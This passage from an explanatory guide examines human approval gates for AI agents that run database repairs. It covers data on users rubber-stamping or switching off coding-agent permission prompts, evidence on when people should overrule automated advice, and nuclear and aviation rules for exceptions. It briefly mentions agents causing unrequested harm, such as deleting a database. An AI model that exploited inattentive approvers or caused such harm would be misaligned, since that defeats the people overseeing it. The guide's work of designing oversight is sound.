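An approver who gives in to this pressure is acting understandably. Suppose a one-minute glance at a database repair catches 15% of harmful proposals and the full ten-minute review catches 70%. Either one costs $100 in staff time, plus $100 for each minute of downtime. The glance prevents $300 of loss and costs $200, for a gain of $100 per request, while the full review gains $300. But the benefit of the full review is accidents that never happen, while its nine extra minutes of downtime appear in the figures every time. If managers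 count only downtime, approvers will learn to glance at requests instead of reviewing them fully.

### What users of coding agents do

The largest body of evidence on approval in everyday use comes from coding agents. When Anthropic introduced the automated approver in Claude Code, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting.

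That contrast suggests that people will push back when they have something they can judge. A plan is in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. But even a careful user would reject far more plans than commands, because rejecting a plan often just means preferring a different approach, while most individual commands are harmless steps in work the user has already requested.

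Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5% of users allowed every such command, and another 43% allowed anything that ran through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users had not turned off.

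Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises research by Anthropic in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes, however, that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

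The interruption rate nearly doubled but remained low, so both descriptions fit the numbers. Experienced users seem to be replacing approval before each action with monitoring during the work, which is reasonable for changes they can reverse but not for deletions. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more relaxed about agents from the start, so the figures don't establish that any individual changed.

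Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading files with passwords or other secrets. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

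This matters because an agent can do damage that never appears in the code it writes. A developer might read every line of a new program and miss that the agent deleted a database while testing the program. Only a fifth of the respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make people review actions more closely either. Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other respondents did.

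Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also see more prompts, and the adjustment may not have fully captured this, so the survey does not show that warnings make people careless. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own behaviour. Approving a prompt "without close review" can be sensible, for example when an agent looks up public documentation. Still, the survey offers no evidence that people who understand the risks will automatically read the prompts.

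### Why a high approval rate proves little

Figures such as 93% and 97% sound like proof of rubber-stamping. They are not, because careful approvers should also allow almost everything if almost everything is sound. In the symbols of the earlier cost rule, with p for the harmful share, d for the detection rate and f for the rate of wrong refusals:

**approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)**

At the database company, p is 2%. An approver who catches 70% of harmful repairs and wrongly refuses 3% of sound ones has an approval rate of 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.30, which is 95.7%. A colleague who refuses 4.3% of requests at random, without reading any of them, has the same approval rate. With 200 requests a month, and the earlier cost of $3,000 for each wrong refusal, the possibilities look like this:

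| Approver | Harmful repairs refused (of 4) | Sound repairs refused (of 196) | Approval rate | Gate's result per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly refuses 3% | 2.8 | 5.9 | 95.7% | Gains $212 |
| Refuses 4.3% at random | 0.2 | 8.5 | 95.7% | Loses $1,141 |
| Makes no mistakes | 4 | 0 | 98% | Gains $900 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | Loses $1,100 |

A perfect approver allows more requests than one who is only careful. A manager who set a target of refusing at least 5% of requests would therefore force the perfect approver to refuse sound repairs.

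An approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch harmful commands. If 2% of Claude Code's prompts were harmful, the same formula would give a 97% approval rate whether users caught every harmful command and wrongly refused 1% of the sound ones, or caught none and wrongly refused 3%. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since users may have become less careful or the agent may have begun proposing fewer things they disliked. The evidence that people rubber-stamp these prompts comes from the 1,053 testers, because in that test the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

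An approval rate of 100% over a long period is more informative. If the company's approvers caught 70% of harmful repairs, the chance that they would miss all four in a month would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. So a month without a refusal means that either the approvers are not catching much or the agent proposed unusually few harmful repairs. A small team with ten requests a month, however, could easily go that long without a harmful one.

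Refusals reveal more about an approver if someone checks whether the refused repairs were harmful. About a third of the careful approver's 8.7 refusals a month stop a harmful repair, compared with one in 50 of the random approver's. Engineers can check this by trying the refused repairs on a copy of the database.

Decision times can reveal the worst cases of automatic approval. Nobody can read a seven-row request, notice an unfinished disk check and think about what it means in two seconds. A long decision time is much weaker evidence of careful review, because the approver may have been looking at something else.

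### Sending fewer and riskier requests

Cutting the number of requests is the best-supported remedy, but the benefit depends on which requests remain. Less repetition may not achieve much alone. Anthropic's testers went from 17% to about 5%, so even if repetition caused the whole decline, preventing it would have gained about 12 percentage points. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts were no better at judging the ones they saw.

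Raising the share of harmful proposals among reviewed requests brings a larger gain. In the earlier example, 12% of the 20 requests selected by a risk score were harmful, instead of 2%. A ten-minute review during an outage still costs $1,100, but it breaks even if approvers catch 9% of harmful requests instead of 55%. Even approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch enough to cover that cost. They might also become more attentive because harmful requests would be less rare.

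A filter that blocks harmful actions itself has the opposite effect on the actions it lets through. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated approver, blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so human review would have caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that got past it.

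This weakens the case for having a person check everything that a classifier has passed. The earlier estimate of about $240 in prevented loss per request assumed that the approver would catch 70% of the harmful proposals the classifier missed. At 5%, the approver would prevent only about $18. The testers' detection rate was already low, and the commands that the classifier wrongly passed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. The company would do better to send its approvers the requests that the classifier scores as uncertain.

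Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

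### Accountability and proof of checking

Mosier and colleagues found that holding airline pilots accountable for their decisions, the traditional remedy for carelessness, had no significant effect on how they handled automation failures. When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there, which is a reason to be cautious about what approvers report afterwards.

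A box marked "I have checked the disk" is weak protection because an approver may tick it without looking, or may sincerely remember a result that never arrived. It is safer for the software to record whether the approver opened the disk check, and to keep the approval button inactive while the result is missing. Approvers can then be held accountable for what they did without investigators relying on anyone's memory, although the record cannot show that the approver understood the result.

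Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting people to verify recommendations than in giving them explanations. They conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that people accept fewer bad recommendations when they put more effort into verification. This is consistent with Lyell and Coiera's finding about difficult checks, because effort helps when approvers actually make it, but they will probably skip a check that demands too much. A gate should therefore require a real check and make it as easy as possible.

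One result from the survey of 203 developers is consistent with this. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This association does not prove that showing diffs makes people careful, and most of the individual review habits in the survey had no such association with any type of action. Still, the database company could, with little effort, require approvers to open the old and new values of a setting before they decide.

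### Judging before seeing the advice

If the agent's recommendation sways approvers, they could form their own view before seeing it. At the database company, the request could first show the symptoms and the results of the checks. The approver would pick the most likely cause from a short list before seeing the agent's diagnosis and command. If the approver's choice differed from the diagnosis, the executor would hold the repair until someone resolved the difference.

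The reasoning is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. Wrong suggestions clearly swayed the radiologists in Dratsch's study, but their higher scores came from mammograms with correct suggestions, so we can't tell from those scores how well they would have judged without advice. An approver who cannot diagnose a database fault will not gain much from guessing first, and may defend the guess against a correct recommendation.

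The extra step also takes time. Five more minutes during an outage cost $500 per request, and detection would have to improve by 25 percentage points to recover that. For a preventive repair, where the only cost is the approver's time, five minutes cost about $50 and an improvement of 2.5 points would be enough. It makes sense to start with preventive repairs, or with the few repairs whose possible losses are very large.

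### Rotation and forced delays

Rotation means replacing approvers before their attention declines. The 1993 flight experiment gives some support to short shifts, since the difference between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that the number of prompts could be a better guide to when to rotate than time on shift. Neither experiment tested rotation, and a new approver might adopt the previous one's assumptions.

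The testers' results also suggest a limit to what rotation can do. If every request went to somebody as fresh as the testers were early in a session, detection would be about 17%. That would prevent $340 of loss per request, which is less than the $1,100 a review costs during an outage. Changing approvers during an incident also adds $500 of downtime if the new approver needs five minutes to find out what has happened. The database company averages fewer than seven requests a day, so it has little to gain from rotation except on days when many arrive together.

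Making people slow down is simple to build into an approval step, but it did not help them find rare targets in visual search research. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second person who searched alongside the first. Neither improved detection. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find the rare ones, and this also increased false alarms.

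Each additional percentage point of wrong refusals costs the database company about $29 per request, while each point of detection is worth $20. To break even, any practice that makes approvers more suspicious in general has to raise detection by about one and a half points for every point it adds to wrong refusals. Seeded faults use the same principle as those bursts, so they carry the same risk.

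Letting approvers change their minds may be more useful than making them pause before answering. In other laboratory searches, people who could correct their last response caught some of their own mistakes, which suggests that they had noticed the target but answered too quickly. The executor could wait 30 seconds after an approval so that the approver can withdraw it. During an outage, this would cost $50 per request and pay for itself if it raised detection by 2.5 points. The company could justify a much longer wait before a deletion, because withdrawing approval is useless once the command has run.

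## Deciding when to overrule the system's recommendation

An approver who reads a request carefully will sometimes disagree with it, but most field studies of overruling have found that it made results worse on average. A minority of people do beat the automated system, and they seem to do so by using relevant information that the system lacks.

### The broken leg

The standard argument for overruling a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compares clinicians' judgement with statistical methods. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The formula may still be sound in general. A broken leg is decisive when it occurs, but broken legs are too rare for the formula's designer to have included them.

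Meehl's book is better known, though, as a case against relying on judgement. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his 1996 preface, where he reports that at most 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician over the statistical method. This is compatible with the broken-leg argument if such decisive facts are rare and people think they see them too often. An engineer can find something unusual in almost any outage and may take it as a reason to distrust the agent.

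The broken leg differs from most hunches because the fact is certain, the formula does not include it, and almost anyone in that condition would stay at home. An approver who is inclined to refuse a repair can test the reason in the same way:

- What do I know that the system does not?
- How reliable is that knowledge?
- Would I make the same decision in every similar case?

An engineer who refuses a rebuild because the database is busy counts the load twice if the agent has already allowed for it. Asking about similar cases exposes reasons that the approver uses only to support a decision already made. For example, if a busy database is a reason to refuse tonight, it was also a reason on the 20 other busy nights when the engineer approved a rebuild.

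### Working out whether a fact is enough

Suppose the orders database slows down one night and the agent proposes moving the database's work to the standby server, a second machine with a copy of the data. The engineer on duty knows that a colleague began upgrading the standby that afternoon and has not finished. The agent has no information about the upgrade because the colleague did not log it. If the copy on the standby is incomplete, the move could lose orders.

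Without this fact, the chance that the proposal is harmful is 2%, the company's usual rate. Bayes' rule gives the chance once the engineer takes the fact into account:

**odds of harm with the fact = odds of harm without it × (how often the fact accompanies harmful proposals ÷ how often it accompanies sound ones)**

Suppose the company's records show unfinished work on the target machine in 60% of harmful proposals and 2% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 200 are harmful and 9,800 are sound. The target machine would have unfinished work in 120 of the harmful proposals and 196 of the sound ones, so the chance of harm when there is unfinished work is 120 out of 316, or 38%. In the formula, multiplying odds of 1 to 49 by 30 gives 30 to 49, which is also 38%.

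The repair is still more likely to be sound than harmful, but the engineer should not allow it on that basis. In the symbols of the earlier cost rule, refusing is better when p·H, the expected loss from a harmful repair, is greater than (1 − p)·B, the expected loss from a wrong refusal. That gives a threshold:

**refuse if p > B ÷ (B + H)**

With H at $100,000 and B at $3,000, the threshold is 2.9%.

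However, the engineer's memory may be wrong. Suppose engineers know about 90% of unfinished work, but also believe there is unfinished work in 5% of the cases where there is none. They would then hold this belief for 56% of harmful proposals and 6.7% of sound ones. When an engineer believes work is unfinished, the chance that the proposal is harmful would be 15%, compared with 38% if that belief were always right. The small error rate makes a large difference because unfinished work is rare, so many of these beliefs would be false alarms.

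The table compares these cases with a vague unease that engineers feel before 30% of harmful repairs and 25% of sound ones:

| What the engineer has | Chance of harm | Expected loss if allowed | Expected loss if refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 2% | $2,000 | $2,900 |
| Vague unease | 2.4% | $2,400 | $2,900 |
| Uncertain memory of unfinished work | 15% | $14,600 | $2,600 |
| Certain knowledge of unfinished work | 38% | $38,000 | $1,900 |

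Refusing a proposal out of unease costs the company about $540 on average, which nobody would notice in a single case. If approvers always did this, they would refuse 2,510 of the 10,000 proposals to stop 60 harmful ones, and the company would take a net loss of about $1.35 million.

The engineer can also call the colleague before deciding. A two-minute call costs $200 in downtime, much less than the expected loss from either allowing or refusing the move based on an uncertain memory. If the colleague doesn't answer, the engineer should refuse the move.

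The threshold depends on the costs. If a longer outage on the busiest shopping day raised the cost of a wrong refusal to $50,000, the threshold would rise to 33%. Certain knowledge would still justify a refusal, but the uncertain memory no longer would. The threshold also rises if the alternative to the agent's repair is risky. If the engineer refuses and then improvises a repair with a 5% chance of causing the same $100,000 of damage, the original threshold of 2.9% rises to about 8%.

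### What happened when people overruled

Few people overrule on the basis of such a calculation. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms filling similar low-skilled service jobs, where the median worker left after 99 days. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The test was useful, since workers stayed about 25% longer after firms introduced it.

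Managers overruled the test when they hired a yellow applicant while a green one was passed over, or a red applicant while a better-rated one was passed over. (Hoffman and colleagues call these hires "exceptions", but the managers weren't skipping a required check.) On average, the 445 managers did this 22% as often as they could have. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time.

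Those managers may have had weaker green applicants to choose from. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but who started work in a later month. Yellow and green applicants passed over in favour of a red one stayed in the job 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, though that estimate is imprecise. At the firms that recorded output, managers who overruled the test more often did not hire more productive workers. The main weakness is that the data cover hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test.

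When a bail judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime if released. This makes it difficult to tell when judges are right to overrule an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by using the near-random assignment of 37,855 cases to 62 judges in a large US city. For each judge, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as the judge did. Keeping that share the same separates a judge's skill at prediction from a preference for leniency.

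Judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues and overruled the algorithm about as often, for defendants with similar records. Their advantage seems to have come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

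The weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points after they heard about another defendant's arrest for serious violence while on pretrial release. An engineer who refuses every rebuild for a week after one goes wrong may be making the same mistake, unless the failure revealed a fault that the other databases share.

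A company would struggle to identify the best 10% of its approvers. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge on average, and most of their estimates for individual judges were still too imprecise to show reliably how good each judge was. The database company's approvers together see only about four harmful proposals a month.

The field study closest to maintenance took place at a retailer of replacement car parts. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha report that merchants reduced profitability by 5.77% when they overruled a data-driven tool. But the overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that the tool has little sales history for a new product, so the merchant's knowledge is more useful.

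*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers could improve forecasts by overruling the model when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but could make them worse when pressure from stakeholders or misaligned incentives influenced their decisions. By analogy, an engineer's doubts about a repair deserve more weight when the company installed the database last week than when the agent has already repaired it 500 times.

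### Noticing that a score is wrong

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than the hiring managers and most of the judges, at least at noticing one kind of error. The hotline staff decide which reports of suspected neglect or abuse the county will investigate. A tool scores each report's risk from 1 to 20 and flags the highest-risk reports for investigation. Staff need a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged report.

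A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the ones it should have displayed, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

If an approver refused 43% of harmful repairs and about 34% of sound ones, a modest difference, the gate would prevent $860 of loss per request but cause about $1,000 in wrong refusals, so it would lose money even if reviews cost nothing.

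Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. After investigation, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others, so staff were responding to real signs of risk.

This is the more relevant result for a repair gate, because an agent that presents a harmful repair as safe has also understated the risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, including information that the fault had kept out of the score. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study looked back at past decisions, so it could not test either explanation. New staff who have always had a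 score might do worse. Both explanations give the database company reason to let approvers read the logs directly and to have them diagnose some faults without the agent.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Laboratory experiments cover a wider range of tasks than these field studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an approver does.

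Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27).

People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

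One of the experiments tested two tasks with the same design, and combining people with the AI helped on only one. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and the combination reached 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, an engineer who could not diagnose a fault without the agent has little basis for rejecting its diagnosis, though the engineer may still know about the unfinished work on the standby.

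*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a much larger update that covers only generative AI. AI agents found and read the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the earlier review, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 results, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain, but the agreement with the earlier review makes the overall finding more credible.

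The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is an association across different experiments, but it fits the broken-leg argument. An approver who redoes the agent's diagnosis and refuses whenever the two differ is relying on their own judgment for a task the agent may do better. The approver can add more by checking what the agent cannot observe, such as unlogged work or a sale that starts in an hour.

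Despite these averages, an approver can be useful even when the agent is more accurate. The careful approver from the earlier comparison, who catches 70% of harmful repairs and wrongly refuses 3% of sound ones, makes the right decision 96.5% of the time, compared with 98% for the agent. That approver still saves the company money because a harmful repair costs as much as 33 wrong refusals.

### Why the studies differ

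Access to useful information that the system lacks explains much of the variation. The hotline staff could look up the facts that the faulty score left out, and the merchants probably knew more than the tool about new products. Most bail judges also had extra information but used it badly. Such information therefore helps only if the person also knows how well it predicts the outcome.

People need feedback to learn when to overrule a recommendation. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to see how their choices turned out. Bail judges cannot learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. An approver at a repair gate finds out quickly when an approved repair goes wrong, but a refused repair never runs. The approver may never learn whether the refusal was right unless someone tries the repair on a copy of the database.

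Missing feedback also makes selective reporting easy. If an engineer refuses 100 repairs at random, about two of the refusals will stop a harmful repair. People will remember those two, but nobody will trace the extra downtime caused by the rest back to the refusals. Recording the reason for each refusal at the time, and later counting all of them, prevents people from judging refusals by the successes alone.

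In the 2026 update, smaller experiments reported larger benefits from giving people AI. This can happen when researchers publish successes more readily than failures, but a second test found no sign of missing studies, so selective publication may not be the explanation.

Incentives can change how often people overrule recommendations without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

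Albright's results are consistent with a recommendation changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who follows the algorithm may be able to share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. An approver who allows a bad repair can likewise cite the agent's recommendation. This adds to the pressure to approve that already comes from managers who judge approvers on downtime.

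None of these studies covered engineers overruling an automated repair, so their percentages should not be applied to an approval gate. Overruling is more promising for repairs than it was for judges or hiring managers, partly because engineers can often check a doubt in minutes, whereas a judge cannot test whether a defendant will return to court. Refusing a repair also usually does little harm compared with running a harmful one. At the database company, refusals are worthwhile overall if at least one in 34 stops a harmful repair, and refusing at random would stop one in 50. An approver therefore needs to be only moderately better than chance, though most of the judges did not meet that standard.

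### When people overrule most of the advice

A high rate of overruling may mean the advice is bad. Hospital prescribing software, for example, can warn doctors that two drugs may interact dangerously. If doctors dismiss most of these warnings, they may be careless, or most of the warnings may not matter for their patients. To find out which, someone has to review a sample of dismissed warnings against the patients' records and judge how many dismissals were appropriate.

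The share of dismissals that were appropriate should be compared with the share that random dismissal would produce. The warning tool described earlier marks all four of the database company's harmful proposals each month, along with about 20 harmless ones, so about 83% of its warnings are false. An engineer with perfect judgement would dismiss only those false warnings and be right every time. If an engineer dismissed 83% of the warnings at random, about 83% of those dismissals would still be appropriate, but on average more than three of the four harmful repairs would get through. A reviewer therefore also has to count the harmful repairs that the engineer let through.

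The bail study shows, by contrast, that frequent overrides don't prove an algorithm is bad. Judges overruled more than half of the recommendations to detain, yet at the same overall release rate, the algorithm would have led to less misconduct than most of the judges did.

When a review finds that people were right to overrule the system, their recorded reasons can help improve it. If engineers keep refusing moves to the standby server because of unlogged work, such as an upgrade, the company should require staff to log that work so that approvers don't have to remember it. The executor should then check the log before any move.

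## Judging whether an exception is justified

An exception sets the approval gate aside for one case, usually because somebody says there is no time to wait. Overruling the agent is not an exception, because the gate stays in force. The nuclear and aviation industries have long had to decide when a person may set aside a safety rule, and their regulations set mostly the same conditions. If anything, the conditions for skipping a repair gate should be stricter, because the company is acting on the agent's judgement, while a reactor operator or pilot who breaks a rule is usually acting on their own.

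### What nuclear and aviation rules allow

Every US nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how the plant may run and tell its operators what to do when equipment fails. Until 1983, the regulations did not let operators depart from them under any circumstances. In proposing a new rule, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1982) explained that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had created a need to shut off the accumulators, tanks that force water into the reactor when its pressure drops, to keep their nitrogen out of the core. The technical specifications prohibited shutting them off because nobody had foreseen this need during licensing.

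The resulting rule is section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It allows "reasonable action" that departs from the licence "in an emergency". The action must be "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety", and no permitted action that would give "adequate or equivalent protection" can be "immediately apparent". Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator, at a minimum, must approve the departure before it happens.

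The words "immediately apparent" make the rule usable because operators only have to find that, in the time they have, they see no permitted action that would work. Proving that none exists could take hours.

New types of reactor come under separate regulations, which the NRC issued in March 2026. The emergency exception in these regulations, section 53.740(h) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, repeats the same conditions almost word for word. The main difference is that a "generally licensed reactor operator" may approve the departure instead of a senior operator at plants whose designs rely less on their operators to limit an accident.

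Following a rule can be risky even without an emergency. If a part fails, for example, a nuclear plant's technical specifications may require it to shut down within a set time. But the NRC regards steady running and full shutdown as the two safest states for a reactor, and moving between them can add risk. The plant can then ask for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce a particular requirement for a short time. Under its staff guidance, *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), the NRC grants one only if the violation will be temporary and clearly won't harm public safety, and if the plant "could not have reasonably avoided the situation".

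Nuclear plants also limit working hours, because tired people make mistakes. Section 26.207, as published by FindLaw, lets a plant waive most of these limits for an individual worker after two findings. A manager must find that the extra hours are "necessary to mitigate or prevent a condition adverse to safety" or, for guards, that the hours are needed to keep the site secure. A trained supervisor must then assess the worker face to face and find "reasonable assurance" that this person can do the extra work safely. The supervisor must consider at least the past 14 days of work, the time of day, and what could happen if the worker's attention slipped.

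In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the shortest of these rules lets a pilot deviate from the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). *In-flight emergency*, in the same code, gives drone pilots almost the same authority.

### Six tests for an exception

These rules suggest six tests, although not every rule states all of them:

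| Test | Reactor emergency | Enforcement discretion | Work-hour waiver | Pilot's emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Immediate need to protect the public | Obeying could cause, for example, a needless shutdown | Prevents or reduces an unsafe condition, or keeps the site secure | Emergency needs immediate action |
| No compliant alternative | None immediately apparent | No time to change the licence | Not stated | Not stated |
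| Risk no greater than that of waiting | Action must be reasonable | No net increase in radiation risk | Worker is fit for the extra work | Not stated |
| Proper authority | Senior operator or equivalent | NRC regional administrator | Manager and trained supervisor | Pilot |
| Narrow scope | Not stated separately | Named requirement and period | Named work and period | Only what the emergency requires |
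| Record | Telephone report to the NRC | Written request and reply | Written reasons | Written report if the regulator asks |

An exception is necessary when serious harm will follow unless someone acts before the normal check can finish. Convenience is not enough; the NRC guidance, for example, rules out enforcement discretion for "operational expediency", planned maintenance and troubleshooting. A shop's lost sales would never qualify under the standard for reactor emergencies, because they don't endanger the public. The database company therefore has to define its own emergencies, such as an outage that costs more than a stated amount per minute.

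Under two of the rules, it also matters whether the emergency was avoidable. Plants should use work-hour waivers, as far as practicable, only for circumstances they could not reasonably have controlled, and the guidance on enforcement discretion says that it is "not a substitute for prior planning". But under the same guidance, staff should not reject a request solely because the plant knew something that could have prevented the problem. The NRC can still penalise the plant for whatever caused the problem. It makes sense for a repair gate to separate approval from blame in the same way. If an engineer ignored a disk warning for a month, keeping the database down for another ten minutes won't undo the mistake, and the company can deal with the engineer's conduct later.

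A hurried supervisor is most likely to skip the test of whether a compliant alternative exists. The NRC did not intend its emergency rule for cases where there was time to amend the licence. At a repair gate, the supervisor should ask whether another approver is free, whether a two-minute check would settle the main doubt, and whether a standing rule already allows a safer step.

The third test compares the risk of making an exception with the risk of following the rule. The guidance on enforcement discretion puts numbers on this. It measures the added chance of damage to the reactor core:

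**added chance of core damage = (yearly rate with the equipment out of service − normal yearly rate) × length of the exception in years**

Under the guideline, an exception should add at most 5 in 10 million to the probability of core damage. If a failed pump raised the rate of core damage by 3.65 in 100,000 per year, a five-day exception would just meet the guideline. The NRC makes its own risk assessment in addition to the plant's and does not treat the guideline as a strict pass mark. The plant can lower the risk with compensating measures, such as assigning people to watch for fires.

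The database company can't calculate its risks so precisely, but it can compare the same two quantities. Waiting has a risk too, so a supervisor who considers only what the repair might break will refuse too many exceptions. Considering only the outage would lead the supervisor to grant too many.

The rules differ most on who can authorize an exception. Pilots decide for themselves, while enforcement discretion must be granted by a senior NRC official with the agreement of headquarters. The difference follows from the time available. In 1982, the NRC considered requiring plants to get its staff's agreement for emergency exceptions but decided against it. It argued that there would be no time, and that asking for agreement would shift responsibility for safety away from the plant, possibly to on-site NRC staff who were not qualified to judge the action.

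Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to make the decision because, as he understood it, ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications and their importance. The NRC's draft *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) stated that the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available. These managers need neither an operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement. This keeps the chain of command clear, but it weakens Gilinsky's reason for the requirement, because a more senior manager may not know what a limit is for. Some plants' security plans required both a manager and a senior operator to agree. For the database company, the best person to make the decision is someone on duty who understands what the review would have checked and did not ask for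 the repair.

The two findings for work-hour waivers are a good model for authority at a gate. People easily confuse whether a repair is needed now with whether it is safe enough. An operations manager can judge the need by looking at lost sales, but somebody who knows databases has to judge the safety, and should do so from recent evidence that the agent did not select. For a work-hour waiver, a supervisor can assess the tired worker no earlier than four hours before the extra work begins. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal the NRC published in June, would let more plants do this assessment remotely, but only with a trained person in the room. The NRC's reason is that video can miss signs such as the smell of alcohol. Similarly, an agent's summary can leave out a disk check that never finished.

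A plant that wants enforcement discretion also bears the burden of proof, and must keep following its licence while the NRC decides. The NRC does not have to agree. At a repair gate, this would mean that the executor waits until a supervisor grants the exception, and does not run the repair if the supervisor does not answer.

Narrow scope limits the damage a mistaken exception can do. For example, under the pilot's rule, an engine fire may justify leaving an assigned altitude but doesn't suspend every other rule. An exception for the index rebuild should cover only that command on that database and expire soon afterwards. It should not give the agent general permission to fix the outage.

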